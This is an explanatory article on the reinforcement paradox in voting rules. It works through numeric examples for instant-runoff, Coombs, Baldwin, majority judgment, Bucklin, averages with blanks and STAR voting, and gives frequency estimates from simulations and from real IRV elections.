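If some voters rank only one candidate, the two basic conditions keep the same form, but B must also satisfy a third inequality. This inequality always holds when every ballot is complete.

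### When the plurality loser can win both parts

A candidate C with the fewest first preferences can never win an IRV election, but C may still be able to win both parts when the electorate is split in two. In a large electorate, this is possible if and only if four conditions hold.

- C's first preferences, together with the B ballots that have C second, outnumber A's first preferences: Z + Y₂ > X.
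- C's first preferences, together with the A ballots that have C second, outnumber B's first preferences: Z + X₂ > Y.
- Fewer than half of the voters rank C last: Z + X₂ + Y₂ > X₁ + Y₁.
- C has more than a quarter of the first preferences: Z > (X + Y)/3.

For C to win both parts, A must be eliminated first in one and B in the other. C benefits from each elimination and cannot have a majority of first preferences in either part.

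In the 297-voter example, all four conditions hold if at least seven of B's 102 supporters put C second. With exactly seven, one part could contain 20 A > B > C ballots, all 50 A > C > B ballots, 95 B > A > C ballots and 71 of the ballots from C's supporters. A drops out with 70 first preferences, and C beats B by 121 to 115. The other part would contain the remaining 30 A > B > C ballots, the seven B > C > A ballots and 24 ballots from C's supporters. B drops out, and C beats A by 31 to 30. So for each of the two losers, there is a way to split the same electorate so that the loser wins both parts.

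C can also have such a split when B has none. This tends to happen when C is a compromise candidate.

| Ranking | All voters | Part 1 | Part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A > C > B | 370 | 125 | 245 |
| B > C > A | 365 | 245 | 120 |
| C > A > B | 265 | 130 | 135 |

Overall, C drops out and A beats B by 635 to 365. But C wins both parts. In Part 1, A drops out and C beats B by 255 to 245, and in Part 2, B drops out and C beats A by the same margin. Every voter ranks C first or second, and C is the Condorcet winner. B cannot win both parts of any split, because 635 of the 1,000 voters rank B last.

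### How much support each candidate needs

A loser needs more than 25% of the first preferences to win both parts. For the runner-up, B, this follows from the majority case. A has less than half of the first preferences, so B and C together have more than half. Since B has more than C, B has more than 25%.

For the plurality loser, it follows from the fact that the winner of any three-candidate count that reaches a final has more than a quarter of the first preferences. The eliminated candidate has fewer first preferences than the winner. The other finalist has fewer than those two combined, since otherwise that finalist would have won, and so has fewer than twice the winner's number. Together, the two rivals therefore have less than three times the winner's number. C must have more than a quarter in both parts, and so overall.

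McCune and Wilson show that neither limit can be raised, because in large electorates there are examples as close to 25% as one likes. The compromise candidate above has 26.5%.

When the runner-up wins both parts, the plurality loser's share can be arbitrarily small. Suppose 494 voters rank A > B > C, 497 rank B > A > C and nine rank C > A > B. C has 0.9% of the first preferences, and A wins the final by 503 to 497. The voters can be split so that one part contains all nine of C's voters, eight of A's and nine of B's. Among these 26 voters, A comes last and B beats C by 17 to 9. Among the other 974, B beats A by 488 to 486.

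Some other IRV paradoxes require all three candidates to be reasonably strong. In an upward monotonicity paradox, for example, the winner would have lost if some voters had ranked the winner higher. This can happen only if each candidate has at least 25% of the first preferences. However, a candidate with almost no support can make the reinforcement paradox possible.

One of the two parts can also be tiny. This election follows a pattern that McCune and Wilson describe for electorates of any size.

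| Ranking | All voters | Part 1 | Part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 1,000 | 2 | 998 |
| B > A > C | 1,001 | 3 | 998 |
| C > A > B | 500 | 4 | 496 |
| C > B > A | 498 | 0 | 498 |

B wins Part 2 by 1,496 to 1,494 after C drops out. B also wins Part 1, beating C by 5 to 4 after A drops out. Yet adding Part 1's nine ballots to Part 2 makes A the winner by 1,500 to 1,499. Six of those nine voters prefer A to B, but this is not visible in Part 1's result because A comes last there.

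### A winner by every count

The paradox can also affect winners with a clear claim, not only those whose claim is doubtful because, for example, they came from behind or beat the Condorcet winner. McCune and Wilson give an example with 3,052 voters.

| Ranking | All voters | Part 1 | Part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 1,001 | 560 | 441 |
| A > C > B | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| B > A > C | 521 | 521 | 0 |
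| B > C > A | 480 | 40 | 440 |
| C > A > B | 561 | 561 | 0 |
| C > B > A | 439 | 0 | 439 |

A has the most first preferences, with 1,051 to 1,001 for B and 1,000 for C. A also beats B one-to-one by 1,612 to 1,440 and C by 1,572 to 1,480. Plurality, IRV and every Condorcet method therefore elect A. The inequalities show that either B or C could still win both parts of a split.

The last two columns show one way to split the ballots so that B wins both parts, even though B loses the whole election by 172 votes. In Part 1, A has 560 first preferences and the others have 561 each, so A is eliminated and B beats C by 1,121 to 561. In Part 2, C has one fewer first preference than B, so C is eliminated and B beats A by 879 to 491.

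B's margins in the two parts are a poor measure of B's support, because the split puts every C > A > B voter in Part 1, where none of their votes transfer to A, and every C > B > A voter in Part 2, where all of their votes transfer to B. Ordinary district boundaries don't separate voters this neatly.

### Other methods that eliminate candidates

A top-two runoff, in which the two candidates with the most first preferences go on to a second round, works like IRV when there are three candidates and voters keep the same preferences between rounds, so it can break consistency in the same way. In an example from Felsenthal, B wins in two separate districts. In the first, which has 17 voters, A is eliminated and B beats C by 10 to 7. In the second, which has 15 voters, B wins an outright majority of 8. When the two districts are merged, C is eliminated instead, and A beats B by 17 to 15.

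The Coombs rule can fail in the same way, as in the earlier example where B won both districts. Nanson's method can too, as can Baldwin's method, which removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score in each round. With three candidates and no ties, the smallest failures that Brandt and colleagues found by computer have 13 voters for Coombs, 16 for Baldwin and 11 for Nanson.

Under IRV, Coombs and Baldwin, if some candidates could be eliminated first in both of two groups of voters, exactly those candidates could be eliminated first in the combined count. This holds because each method uses a scoring rule to pick the loser of a round, and scores add across groups. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer call this property "consistency at the bottom" in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules*. Using Young's theorem, they prove that, under mild conditions, methods that repeatedly remove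 the lowest scorer are the only ones that have this property and rank the remaining candidates as if the eliminated one had never stood.

*Note on an Axiomatization of the Baldwin Rule* (2026) uses the same property to single out Baldwin's method, replacing the conditions in Young's characterisation of the Borda count with versions about last place. Nanson's method has a weaker property, which *Recursive Borda Aggregation* calls "bottom consistency". A candidate eliminated in the first round in both groups is also eliminated in the first round of the merged count, because two Borda scores at or below their group's average add up to a total at or below the merged average.

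Consistency at the bottom guarantees that if two districts have the same weakest candidate, that candidate will also be the weakest after the districts merge. But a candidate who wins both districts can still lose the merged election if the districts disagree about who is weakest. Lederer does not regard consistency at the bottom as a merit in itself and writes of a "struggle to see why this condition would be desirable".

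## Ratings that are not simply summed: medians, averages and runoffs

Score voting avoids the reinforcement paradox because it adds the ratings. If the same ballots are combined in another way, a candidate can win every district and still lose overall. With only two candidates, Condorcet methods and IRV avoid this because they reduce to a majority vote, but it can still happen with medians or with averages that skip blanks.

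### Medians

Under majority judgment, the candidate with the highest median grade wins, and if the two middle grades differ, the lower one counts as the median. If candidates tie, officials remove one median grade from each and repeat until the medians differ.

Here are ten voters in two groups. The last row counts the same ballots by score voting, with 3 points for Excellent, 2 for Good, 1 for Fair and 0 for Poor.

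| | Group 1 | Group 2 | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's grades | 3 Excellent, 2 Poor | 3 Fair, 2 Poor | 3 Excellent, 3 Fair, 4 Poor |
| B's grades | 5 Fair | 2 Fair, 3 Poor | 7 Fair, 3 Poor |
| Medians of A and B | Excellent, Fair | Fair, Poor | Fair, Fair |
| Majority judgment | A wins | A wins | B wins |
| Score voting | A wins, 9 to 5 | A wins, 3 to 2 | A wins, 12 to 7 |

In the merged electorate, A and B both have a median grade of Fair. After officials remove two Fair grades from each candidate, A's median drops to Poor and B's stays at Fair, so B wins. Yet in each group, three of the five voters graded A higher than B.

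The tallies themselves add across groups. The table below gives the number of voters who grade A at or above each level, and the same count for B.

| Level | Group 1 | Group 2 | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Fair or better | 3, 5 | 3, 2 | 6, 7 |

A wins Group 1 because a majority there rates A Excellent. In Group 2 and in the merged count, the result depends on how many voters rate each candidate at least Fair. B led by that measure in Group 1, 5 to 3, but it did not affect the result there. IRV has the same weakness, except that the final opponent changes between groups instead of the deciding grade.

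Bucklin voting is similar to majority judgment but uses ranked ballots. Officials count first preferences, and if no candidate has a majority, they add second preferences, then third, until one does. The candidate with the largest count wins. Electowiki's *Majority Judgment* describes majority judgment as a form of Bucklin voting that allows equal ranks. Bucklin fails in the same way as majority judgment.

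| Ranking | Group 1 | Group 2 | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| B > A > C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B > C > A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C > A > B | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A wins Group 1 with three of five first preferences. No candidate has a majority of first preferences in Group 2, and adding second preferences gives A 4, B 3 and C 3, so A wins there too. Among all ten voters, A and B have four first preferences each, and adding second preferences gives B 8 and A 7, so B wins.

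One of the groups can be a single voter. Kemm (2023), in *Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections*, imagines 21 students choosing between a high ropes course and the zoo.

| Students | High ropes | Zoo |
|---|---|---|
| 10 eager | Cool! | Nice |
| 10 reluctant | Ok | Help, no! |
| 1 in between | Ok | Nice |

The zoo wins with a median of Nice against Ok for the ropes, although 20 of the 21 students prefer the ropes. If one eager student stays at home, the zoo's median drops to "Help, no!" and the ropes win, which is a no-show paradox. It is also a reinforcement paradox, because the eager student alone would choose the ropes and so would the other 20, but together they choose the zoo.

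### Consistent grades, inconsistent winners

In *Judge*, Balinski and Laraki accept that majority judgment fails join-consistency, which requires that if both parts of an electorate rank A above B, the whole electorate does too. They argue that it passes a more suitable test, grade-join-consistency, which considers one candidate at a time. If A's grade is at least Good in both parts, it must be at least Good in the whole.

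Majority judgment satisfies grade-join-consistency because a candidate's median is at least Good exactly when more than half of the voters give Good or better. If more than half do so in each part, more than half do so overall. Likewise, a candidate whose median is below Good in both parts has a median below Good overall. *Grading and Ranking Large number of candidates*, a 2023 paper, motivates a similar condition with a regulator who surveys two towns. If a candidate gets the same grade in both, a single survey of the combined population should also give that grade.

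A candidate who wins both groups therefore also wins the combined election if a single grade separates that candidate from every rival in both groups, for example if A is at least Good and everyone else is below Good in each group. No grade does this in the ten-voter election. Fair separates the candidates in Group 2 but not in Group 1, where both are at least Fair. Balinski and Laraki argue that failures of join-consistency are not very troubling because the two groups hold such different opinions of the candidates. Here, Group 1 does rate A Excellent, while Group 2 rates A only Fair.

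They also concede that adding points is the only join-consistent method that uses grades, but they reject it on two grounds. One is that the sums are "meaningless" in the sense of measurement theory, which allows addition only if equal steps on a scale represent equal amounts. A rise in pain from 2 to 3, for example, may not equal a rise from 8 to 9. In the ten-voter election, suppose the four grades earn 10, 9, 8 and 0 points instead of 3, 2, 1 and 0. B now wins by 56 to 54. Score voting is join-consistent with either set of numbers, but the choice of numbers decides the election, while the medians depend only on the order of the grades.

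This objection is stronger against converting words into points than against score voting, where voters write the numbers themselves and know that officials will add them. In score voting, a rating of 4 is an amount of voting power, whether or not it also measures anything.

The other argument for medians is that they are harder to manipulate. Balinski and Laraki took the marks of nine judges for the six leading skaters at a 2001 championship. With averages, any one judge could have produced exactly the order they preferred by changing their marks. With medians, only one judge could have done so, although six others could still have changed some skater's place. A voter who has already graded a candidate above the median cannot raise the median by giving an even higher grade.

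*The Majority Judgement voting procedure* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2008) critically evaluated majority judgement soon after the method appeared, and reviewers of Balinski and Laraki's later book objected to the no-show paradox. The reply is that a newcomer never hurts the leading candidate by giving that candidate at least their current median and the rival a grade below that median. The paradox therefore arises only with a voter who sees fairly little difference between the two, like the eager student who grades the outings "Cool!" and "Nice".

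Some critics also doubt that voters share an understanding of the grades. One advocate of approval voting thought that many voters would give their favourites the top grade and serious rivals the bottom one. Jack Nagel suggested that several grades might tempt voters to exaggerate even without information about the race. Balinski and Laraki (2017), in *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule*, reply that experience so far does not show this. In an experiment alongside the 2007 French presidential election, over a third of voters gave their highest grade to at least two candidates.

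On consistency, the critics answer that an election fills an office, and grade-join-consistency does not protect the person who should fill it. A's grade of Fair in the merged ten-voter election is reasonable, since one of the two groups also gave A that grade, but A still loses after winning both groups. This objection can't settle the choice between median rules and all others, though. Felsenthal recommends Kemeny's method or Copeland's, which elects the candidate with the most pairwise wins, and both can also reject a candidate who wins in both groups.

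### Fewer grades

With only two grades, majority judgment elects the candidate with the most top grades. This is approval voting, so it is consistent. With three grades the no-show paradox cannot happen, but the reinforcement paradox can, as it did with the ten voters above, who used only Excellent, Fair and Poor.

Kemm looked for a weaker guarantee with three grades: positive, neutral and negative. A candidate's score is the number of positive grades if these outnumber the negative ones, and otherwise minus the number of negative grades. The highest score wins, which gives the same result as majority judgment. Kemm's theorem states that if A wins both parts, and A's score has the same sign in both, then A wins the whole. This is true when the sign is negative but not when it is positive, as this 14-voter election shows.

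| | Part 1 | Part 2 | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: positive, neutral, negative | 1, 6, 0 | 3, 4, 0 | 4, 10, 0 |
| B: positive, neutral, negative | 3, 0, 4 | 2, 5, 0 | 5, 5, 4 |
| Scores of A and B under Kemm's formula | 1, −4 | 3, 2 | 4, 5 |
| Score voting (+1, 0, −1) | A wins, 1 to −1 | A wins, 3 to 2 | A wins, 4 to 1 |

A wins both parts with a positive score, but B wins the whole by 5 to 4. The proof does not account for B's three positive grades in Part 1. Those grades don't affect B's score there, because the negative grades outnumber them, but they do once the parts are merged. Balinski and Laraki's version of the guarantee is correct. It requires each candidate, not only the winner, to have the same sign and median grade in both parts.

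### Between the median and the mean

*Deepest Voting* (Aubin, Gannaz and colleagues, 2021) places the median and the mean in one family of rules, each defined by a number p. A candidate's final grade is the value x that minimizes the sum of |grade − x|ᵖ over all voters. With p = 1 this is the median, and with p = 2 it is the mean. As p grows, extreme grades matter more, and in the limit the final grade is the midpoint between the candidate's best and worst grades.

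Aubin and colleagues prove that for every p from 1 upwards, except 2, the rule suffers from both the reinforcement paradox and the no-show paradox. The midpoint rule gives a simple example of the reinforcement paradox. Suppose two voters score A at 5 and 5 and B at 0 and 9, while two others score A at 2 and 2 and B at 1 and 1. A wins the first pair by 5 to 4.5 and the second by 2 to 1, but among all four voters B wins by 4.5 to 3.5. If the scores are added instead, A wins the first pair 10 to 9, the second 4 to 2, and the whole group 14 to 11.

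Even so, they do not think the paradoxes are serious defects when voters grade the candidates. A voter who rates one candidate 0 and another barely above 0 has hardly supported either, so it may be acceptable if that ballot makes the slightly preferred candidate lose. This argument is close to Balinski and Laraki's defence and has the same limit, because such a voter may still care a great deal about which of the two wins.

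### Averages when voters leave blanks

Ranking candidates by mean rating gives the same order as ranking them by total only because every total is divided by the same number of voters. If voters may leave candidates blank and officials average only the ratings given, the divisor can differ between candidates. In this example, each group has 100 voters and ratings run from 0 to 10.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both |
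|---|---|---|---|
| A: raters, total | 10, 90 | 90, 270 | 100, 360 |
| B: raters, total | 90, 765 | 10, 25 | 100, 790 |
| Averages of A and B | 9, 8.5 | 3, 2.5 | 3.6, 7.9 |
| Winner by average | A | A | B |
| Winner by total, blank = 0 | B, 765 to 90 | A, 270 to 25 | B, 790 to 360 |

A leads by half a point in each group but trails by 4.3 points overall. This is the familiar form of Simpson's paradox, because averages are rates. Group 1 rates generously and Group 2 harshly. Only a tenth of A's ratings come from Group 1, so A's overall average is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.6. Nine tenths of B's ratings come from Group 1, so B's is 0.9 × 8.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 7.9. If each group supplied the same share of A's ratings as of B's, A would also lead overall.

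Like medians, these averages are consistent as grades. A's overall average must lie between 3 and 9, and B's between 2.5 and 8.5, but those ranges overlap so much that they give little indication of who wins. The tallies can still be added across districts, as long as each district reports both the total and the number of raters for each candidate.

Averaging also fails the participation criterion. Suppose one more voter joins Group 1 and rates A 1 and B 0. A's average falls to 91/11, about 8.27, and B's only to 765/91, about 8.41. B now wins the group because of a voter who preferred A. A has fewer raters than B, so each new rating moves A's average much further.

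Requiring a minimum number of ratings does not remove the problem. Both candidates in the table have at least ten raters in each group, so they would pass a threshold of ten.

Counting a blank as zero removes the inconsistency, because the method is then plain score voting. With blanks as zero, B wins Group 1 in the table and A wins Group 2, so the combined count has no shared winner to overturn. Any other fixed value would also work. If a blank counts as 5, B wins Group 1 by 815 to 540, Group 2 by 475 to 320 and the whole by 1,290 to 860. Consistency requires a fixed value but not a particular one, and the choice can change a district's winner, as it does in Group 2.

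Counting a blank as zero gives a voter who knows nothing about a candidate the same effect as one who detests them. If 60 of 100 voters rate a newcomer 8 and the other 40 leave a blank, while all 100 rate a familiar rival 5, the rival wins by 500 to 480.

Kemm thinks this drawback is acceptable, and would treat a missing grade as the lowest one under majority judgment too. Kemm's mock mayoral election includes a candidate, Uma Unknown, whom 16% of voters mark as good, 1% mark as OK and 83% leave unmarked. If only the voters who marked each candidate are counted, Uma has the highest share of "good" marks, at 94%. Ignoring blanks could therefore let a small group of supporters elect someone most voters had never heard of.

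Aubin and colleagues suggest instead that leaving missing grades out may be more appropriate politically. Cut the Knot's *Majority Judgement*, a review of Balinski and Laraki's book, finds no clear way to treat blanks and notes that replacing them with the lowest grade may change the outcome. For a public election, the case for counting blanks as zero seems stronger. If the ballot states this rule, voters can avoid the zero by writing a number, whereas no voter can prevent the reversal in the table.

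### STAR voting

STAR stands for "score then automatic runoff". Voters rate the candidates from 0 to 5, and the two with the highest totals become finalists. In the runoff, the finalist rated higher on more ballots wins. A ballot counts as one full vote for the finalist rated higher on it, however small the difference, and a ballot that rates both equally counts for neither.

| Ratings of A, B, C | Group 1 | Group 2 |
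|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4, 5, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 5, 0, 5 | 0 | 2 |

The results are as follows.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals of A, B, C | 14, 13, 0 | 14, 8, 10 | 28, 21, 10 |
| Finalists | A and B | A and C | A and B |
| STAR | A wins, 2 to 1 | A wins, 4 to 0 | B wins, 5 to 4 |
| Score voting | A wins | A wins | A wins |

Four of the six voters in Group 2 prefer B to A, but B has only the third-highest total there and misses the runoff. When the groups are merged, B reaches the runoff against A, and those four preferences outweigh A's one-vote lead in Group 1. Scores add across groups, and so do runoff votes between the same two candidates, but A faces a different opponent in Group 2's runoff.

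Four voters in that example give nobody more than 2 stars, which is unusual. The paradox still occurs if we replace Group 2 with 12 voters who all give their favourite 5 stars and their last choice 0.

| Ratings of A, B, C | Voters |
|---|---|
| 4, 5, 0 | 3 |
| 0, 5, 4 | 4 |
| 5, 0, 4 | 5 |

The totals are 37 for A, 35 for B and 36 for C, and A beats C by 8 to 4. When these ballots are merged with Group 1's, the totals are 51 for A, 48 for B and 36 for C, and B beats A by 8 to 7.

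If both groups have the same two finalists, a candidate who wins in both groups also wins after the groups merge. Each finalist outscores every non-finalist in both groups, and therefore overall, so the merged election has the same two finalists, and the winner's leads over the other finalist add. The same guarantee holds for IRV when both groups eliminate candidates in the same order.

STAR can also overturn a result that every Condorcet method would preserve. In a group of seven, suppose four voters give A 1 star and three give B 5 stars, with zeros for everyone else. B leads on stars by 15 to 4, but A wins the runoff by 4 to 3. In a group of five, three voters give A 1 star and two give C 5 stars, again with zeros for everyone else, and A wins the runoff by 3 to 2. A is the Condorcet winner in both groups and overall. But when the groups are merged, B has 15 stars, C has 10 and A has 7,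 so A misses the runoff and B beats C by 3 to 2. The example relies on unusual ballots, because A's supporters could have put A in the runoff by giving A more than one star.

Officials can still count the ballots in parts. According to STAR Voting, each batch of ballots yields every candidate's total score and a pairwise matrix. The matrix contains the batch's vote counts for every possible runoff, so officials can record it before they know who the finalists are.

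## How often splitting an electorate changes the winner

Estimates of how often IRV produces the reinforcement paradox range from about one election in 5,000 to about one in four, because researchers measure it differently. They get the low figure by merging two separate electorates and checking whether a candidate who won both loses the combined election. They get the high figure by taking a single election and checking whether its ballots can be split into two groups that would both elect the same losing candidate.

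### Merging two electorates

Plassmann and Tideman (2013) argue in *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?* that how often a voting method produces paradoxes matters more than which ones it can produce. The Borda count, for example, can reject a candidate whom more than half of the voters rank first, but in their simulations this happened at most once in 2,500 elections with 1,000 or more voters. Under antiplurality it happened about once in 34 elections.

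One simulation study used a spatial model, in which voters rank candidates by how close the candidates are to their own position. The researchers fitted the model to rankings from real elections and surveys, then generated a million elections for each of 16 electorate sizes between 10 and 1,000,001 voters. To test for the reinforcement paradox, they drew ballots for two elections and merged them. With at least 1,000 voters, IRV produced the paradox about 0.02% of the time. For comparison, IRV produced a tie or at least one of eight other paradoxes in 0.39% of the elections with a million voters.

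Courtin and three co-authors (2010) showed in *The reinforcement axiom under sequential positional rules* that every method of eliminating candidates round by round using positional scores can produce the paradox. They also estimated how often it occurs under two standard models of voters. In the impartial culture model, each voter picks one of the possible rankings at random. In the impartial anonymous culture (IAC) model, every possible list of ballot counts is equally likely. They found the paradox so rare that "one should not be unduly worried about its theoretical possibility".

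Splitting an electorate rarely changes the winner, partly because several things have to happen together. The two groups must elect the same candidate but eliminate different candidates first, and the shared winner must lose the merged count, either by being eliminated first or by losing the final round.

If two large groups behave like random samples from the same model and already agree on a winner, merging them will almost never change the result. But real districts are not random samples, and a city and its suburbs may differ in ways that the model leaves out. We also can't tell from a simulated rate whether a particular election was vulnerable to such a change.

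### Splitting one election

Plassmann and Tideman considered dividing a single simulated election, but they saw "no obvious way" to do it that would give both parts a realistic mix of rankings. McCune and Wilson don't have to choose a split, because their inequalities for three-candidate elections show whether any split would let a loser win both parts.

They give two main reasons for counting this way. First, a real election comes as one set of ballots, so it is natural to ask whether that election shows the paradox. Second, researchers also count monotonicity paradoxes this way. An election qualifies if a suitable group of voters exists, whether or not any of them would have changed their ballots.

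The drawback is that the test is very easy to pass. There are about 10³⁰¹ ways to divide 1,001 voters into two groups, and one suitable division is enough. The main condition for the runner-up is not demanding either. It amounts to saying that the runner-up's total in the final round must exceed the winner's total in the first round. If every ballot is complete and the final ends 55% to 45%, the condition holds whenever the winner started with less than 45% of the first preferences. (Fewer than half of the voters must also rank the runner-up last.)

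McCune and Wilson calculated exact probabilities for large electorates under IAC. For each of the other models, they simulated 100,000 elections with 1,001 voters per election, and found that other electorate sizes gave similar results. The table gives the share of elections in which at least one loser could win both parts of a split.

| Model | All elections | Elections where nobody has a majority of first preferences |
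|---|---|---|
| IAC, complete ballots | 24.9% | 56.8% |
| IAC, some voters rank only one candidate | 25.3% | 44.6% |
| Voters and candidates on a line, one central peak | 16.6% | 40.1% |
| The same, with two equal peaks | 16.7% | 34.1% |
| The same, with one peak 50% larger than the other | 11.5% | 26.5% |
| Impartial culture | 100% | 100% |

The two ways of counting give very different results in the last row. When voters choose rankings at random, all six rankings are about equally common, so the candidates are nearly level in every comparison and the inequalities hold easily. Nearly every close election has some split that favours a loser, but two groups drawn at random seldom form such a split. Courtin's group used the same model and found the paradox rare.

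Susceptibility therefore depends heavily on how competitive the elections are. McCune and Wilson also used a family of models with an adjustable setting. At one end of the range, 3.5% of elections lacked a majority winner and 1.3% were susceptible. At another setting, 78% lacked a majority winner and 54% were susceptible.

In the models with voters on a line, almost no election had both a split that the runner-up could win and a split that the plurality loser could win. With unequal peaks, the plurality loser was more likely than the runner-up to be able to win a split, at 6.5% against 5.1%. McCune and Wilson suggest that this is because a candidate in the centre is on the slope of the larger peak, and so gets more first preferences than a central candidate usually would.

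### What 416 real elections show

McCune and Wilson collected the ballots of 416 single-winner IRV elections: 331 political elections in the United States, 58 Scottish local elections and 27 internal elections of the American Psychological Association. Because the inequalities cover only three candidates, they ran the IRV count in larger elections until three remained, then tested the resulting three-candidate election.

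| Elections | Number | Without a majority candidate | Susceptible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidates from the start | 132 | 64 | 19 (14.4%) |
| Reduced to three | 284 | 210 | 84 (29.6%) |
| All | 416 | 274 | 103 (24.8%) |

Reduced elections fail the test more often, mainly because fewer of them have a majority candidate. The reduction can also change whether an election passes. A split that works with three candidates may fail when the other candidates are restored, and an election that passes with three might have failed with all of its candidates.

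The overall figure almost equals the 24.9% under IAC. This is unusual because IAC tends to exaggerate how often IRV's other paradoxes occur. No model matched the real data in every respect. In 30 elections the plurality loser could win both parts of a split, and in all 30 the runner-up could too. The models with voters on a line predict that this almost never happens.

One of the 30 was the 2022 election for Alaska's Senate District E, where Cathy Giessel beat Roger Holland and Roselynn Cacy. McCune and Wilson found one split of the voters in which Holland wins both parts and another in which Cacy wins both. These are the first preferences and the final rounds.

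| | All ballots | Holland's split, part 1 | Holland's split, part 2 | Cacy's split, part 1 | Cacy's split, part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giessel | 5,653 | 624 | 5,029 | 2,000 | 3,653 |
| Holland | 5,535 | 504 | 5,031 | 2,650 | 2,885 |
| Cacy | 5,521 | 486 | 5,035 | 2,050 | 3,471 |
| Final round | Giessel beats Holland, 7,883 to 5,953 | Holland beats Giessel, 737 to 735 | Holland beats Cacy, 6,887 to 6,337 | Cacy beats Holland, 3,350 to 2,850 | Cacy beats Giessel, 3,701 to 3,678 |

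Giessel won the real final by 1,930 votes, but only 132 votes separated the three candidates in the first round. Holland's split relies on that narrow gap. In its first part Holland wins the final by two votes, and in its second part Giessel comes last in the first round by two. Nothing is known to connect the voters in either part, so neither Holland nor Cacy could point to a community that had been overruled.

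The main condition can hold even when the third candidate is weak. In the 2023 election for Ward 7 of the Minneapolis city council, the third candidate, Foxworth, had 3.6% of the first preferences. Cashman led Graham by 3,869 to 3,810 in the first round and won the final by 4,054 to 3,878. Cashman was also the plurality winner and the Condorcet winner, and the election showed none of the better-known IRV paradoxes. But Graham's 3,878 votes in the final were nine more than Cashman's 3,869 in the first round, so the condition holds.

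Graham wins both groups under the following split. The first group contains 221 ballots ranking Cashman > Graham > Foxworth, 225 with Graham first, and the 222 Foxworth ballots that don't have Graham second. Cashman comes last in this group by one vote and is eliminated, and Graham then beats Foxworth by 446 to 222. In the second group, which contains the other 7,301 ballots, Foxworth is eliminated and Graham beats Cashman by 3,653 to 3,648.

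A loser needs over 25% of the first preferences to win both parts, so the losers who could do so had more support than Foxworth. The weakest runner-up in the data had 28.9%, in San Francisco's 2018 mayoral election, and the weakest plurality loser had 26.9%, in the 2008 election for Pierce County Executive in Washington state. Both shares are measured after the field is reduced to three candidates.

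### Resampling the ballots

An election that barely satisfies the inequalities might stop satisfying them if a few people had voted differently. McCune and Wilson tested this by bootstrapping, which means building new elections from an old one's ballots. They drew ballots at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, until they had 1,001, or as many as the original election if it had fewer. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 416 elections.

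Of the 416,000 resampled elections, 25.0% were susceptible, almost the same share as in the original elections. For 54 of the 103 susceptible originals, at least 90% of the resampled versions were susceptible too, so in about half of the cases susceptibility does not depend on a few ballots.

Minneapolis Ward 7 was one of the fragile cases, with 337 susceptible versions out of 1,000. This is expected, since the condition holds there by nine votes out of nearly 8,000. In a sample of 1,001 ballots, that margin shrinks to about one vote, and chance alone moves it by about 30.

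Resampling can also make an election susceptible when the original was not. Of the 416 elections, 103 were susceptible to begin with, but 241 had at least one susceptible resampled version. McCune and Wilson point out that resampling does not produce every paradox so readily. In a smaller set of American elections, each resampled 10,000 times, only five ever showed the spoiler effect, in which a losing candidate's presence changes the winner.

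Bootstrapping tests whether an election stays susceptible from sample to sample, not whether its winner stays the same. It also exaggerates the uncertainty in large elections, because a sample of 1,001 varies more than an electorate of 8,000 would. By a rough calculation, about a quarter of the Ward 7 samples would have elected Graham, who lost the real final by 176 votes. Bootstrapping also does not answer the main objection, that an election may be susceptible in sample after sample and still have no split that means anything to voters.

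### Splits that follow real boundaries

McCune and Wilson accept this objection, so they also looked for splits along geographical lines. Ideally they would have looked at education or race as well, but ballot records don't include either. Some American records do show where people voted. They give the precinct in 304 elections and also a larger district, such as a state legislative district, in 84.

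In this test, each precinct must go entirely into one part or the other. For elections with up to 16 precincts, McCune and Wilson tried every combination, of which there are 32,767 for 16 precincts. For larger elections, they used integer programming. A variable for each precinct is 0 or 1 depending on which part it joins, and linear constraints require a chosen loser to win both parts, with a specified candidate eliminated first in each. A solver either finds values that satisfy all the constraints or proves that none exist.

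| Parts made up of | Elections tested | Susceptible | Who could win both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole precincts | 304 | 9 (3.0%) | the runner-up in 8, the plurality loser in 1 |
| Whole districts | 84 | 1 (1.2%) | the plurality loser |

The drop from about 25% to 3% makes sense because an arbitrary split can put every voter with a particular ranking in the same part, whereas every precinct contains a mixture of rankings. The test is still lenient, because the precincts in each part need not be neighbours. For several of the nine elections, McCune and Wilson could not find a division that would look natural on a map.

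The clearest case is the 2022 school board election in Oakland's District 4, which also had a counting error. Mike Hutchinson won, Nick Resnick was the runner-up and Pecolia Manigo came third. If the district's 16 precincts are split into the two northernmost and the other 14, Resnick wins both groups. He also wins both parts in three other splits, each of which separates a single precinct from the rest of the district.

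**Portland.** In 2021, Portland, Maine, used IRV four times in a row to fill four commission seats, removing each winner before the next count. Eleven candidates ran, and Marpheen Chann won the first seat ahead of Nasreen Sheikh-Yousef. These are the counts with three candidates left, with the electorate split so that the absentee ballots and three precincts form one part.

| | All voters | Absentee ballots and three precincts | Other eight precincts |
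|---|---|---|---|
| Chann | 2,619 | 1,301 | 1,318 |
| Sheikh-Yousef | 3,379 | 1,324 | 2,055 |
| Third candidate | 2,408 | 1,361 | 1,047 |
| Final round | Chann beats Sheikh-Yousef, 3,695 to 3,520 | Sheikh-Yousef beats the third candidate, 1,913 to 1,733 | Sheikh-Yousef beats Chann, 2,131 to 1,821 |

The three precincts are in the north-west of the city, so one could say that Sheikh-Yousef won both the north-west and the rest of the city but lost the seat. That counts absentee voters as north-western, although they live all over Portland. A second division groups the same absentee ballots with four eastern precincts instead, and Sheikh-Yousef wins both of its parts too. In the first part of the table, Chann would have beaten Sheikh-Yousef head-to-head by 1,874 to 1,389, but was eliminated after finishing 23 votes behind.

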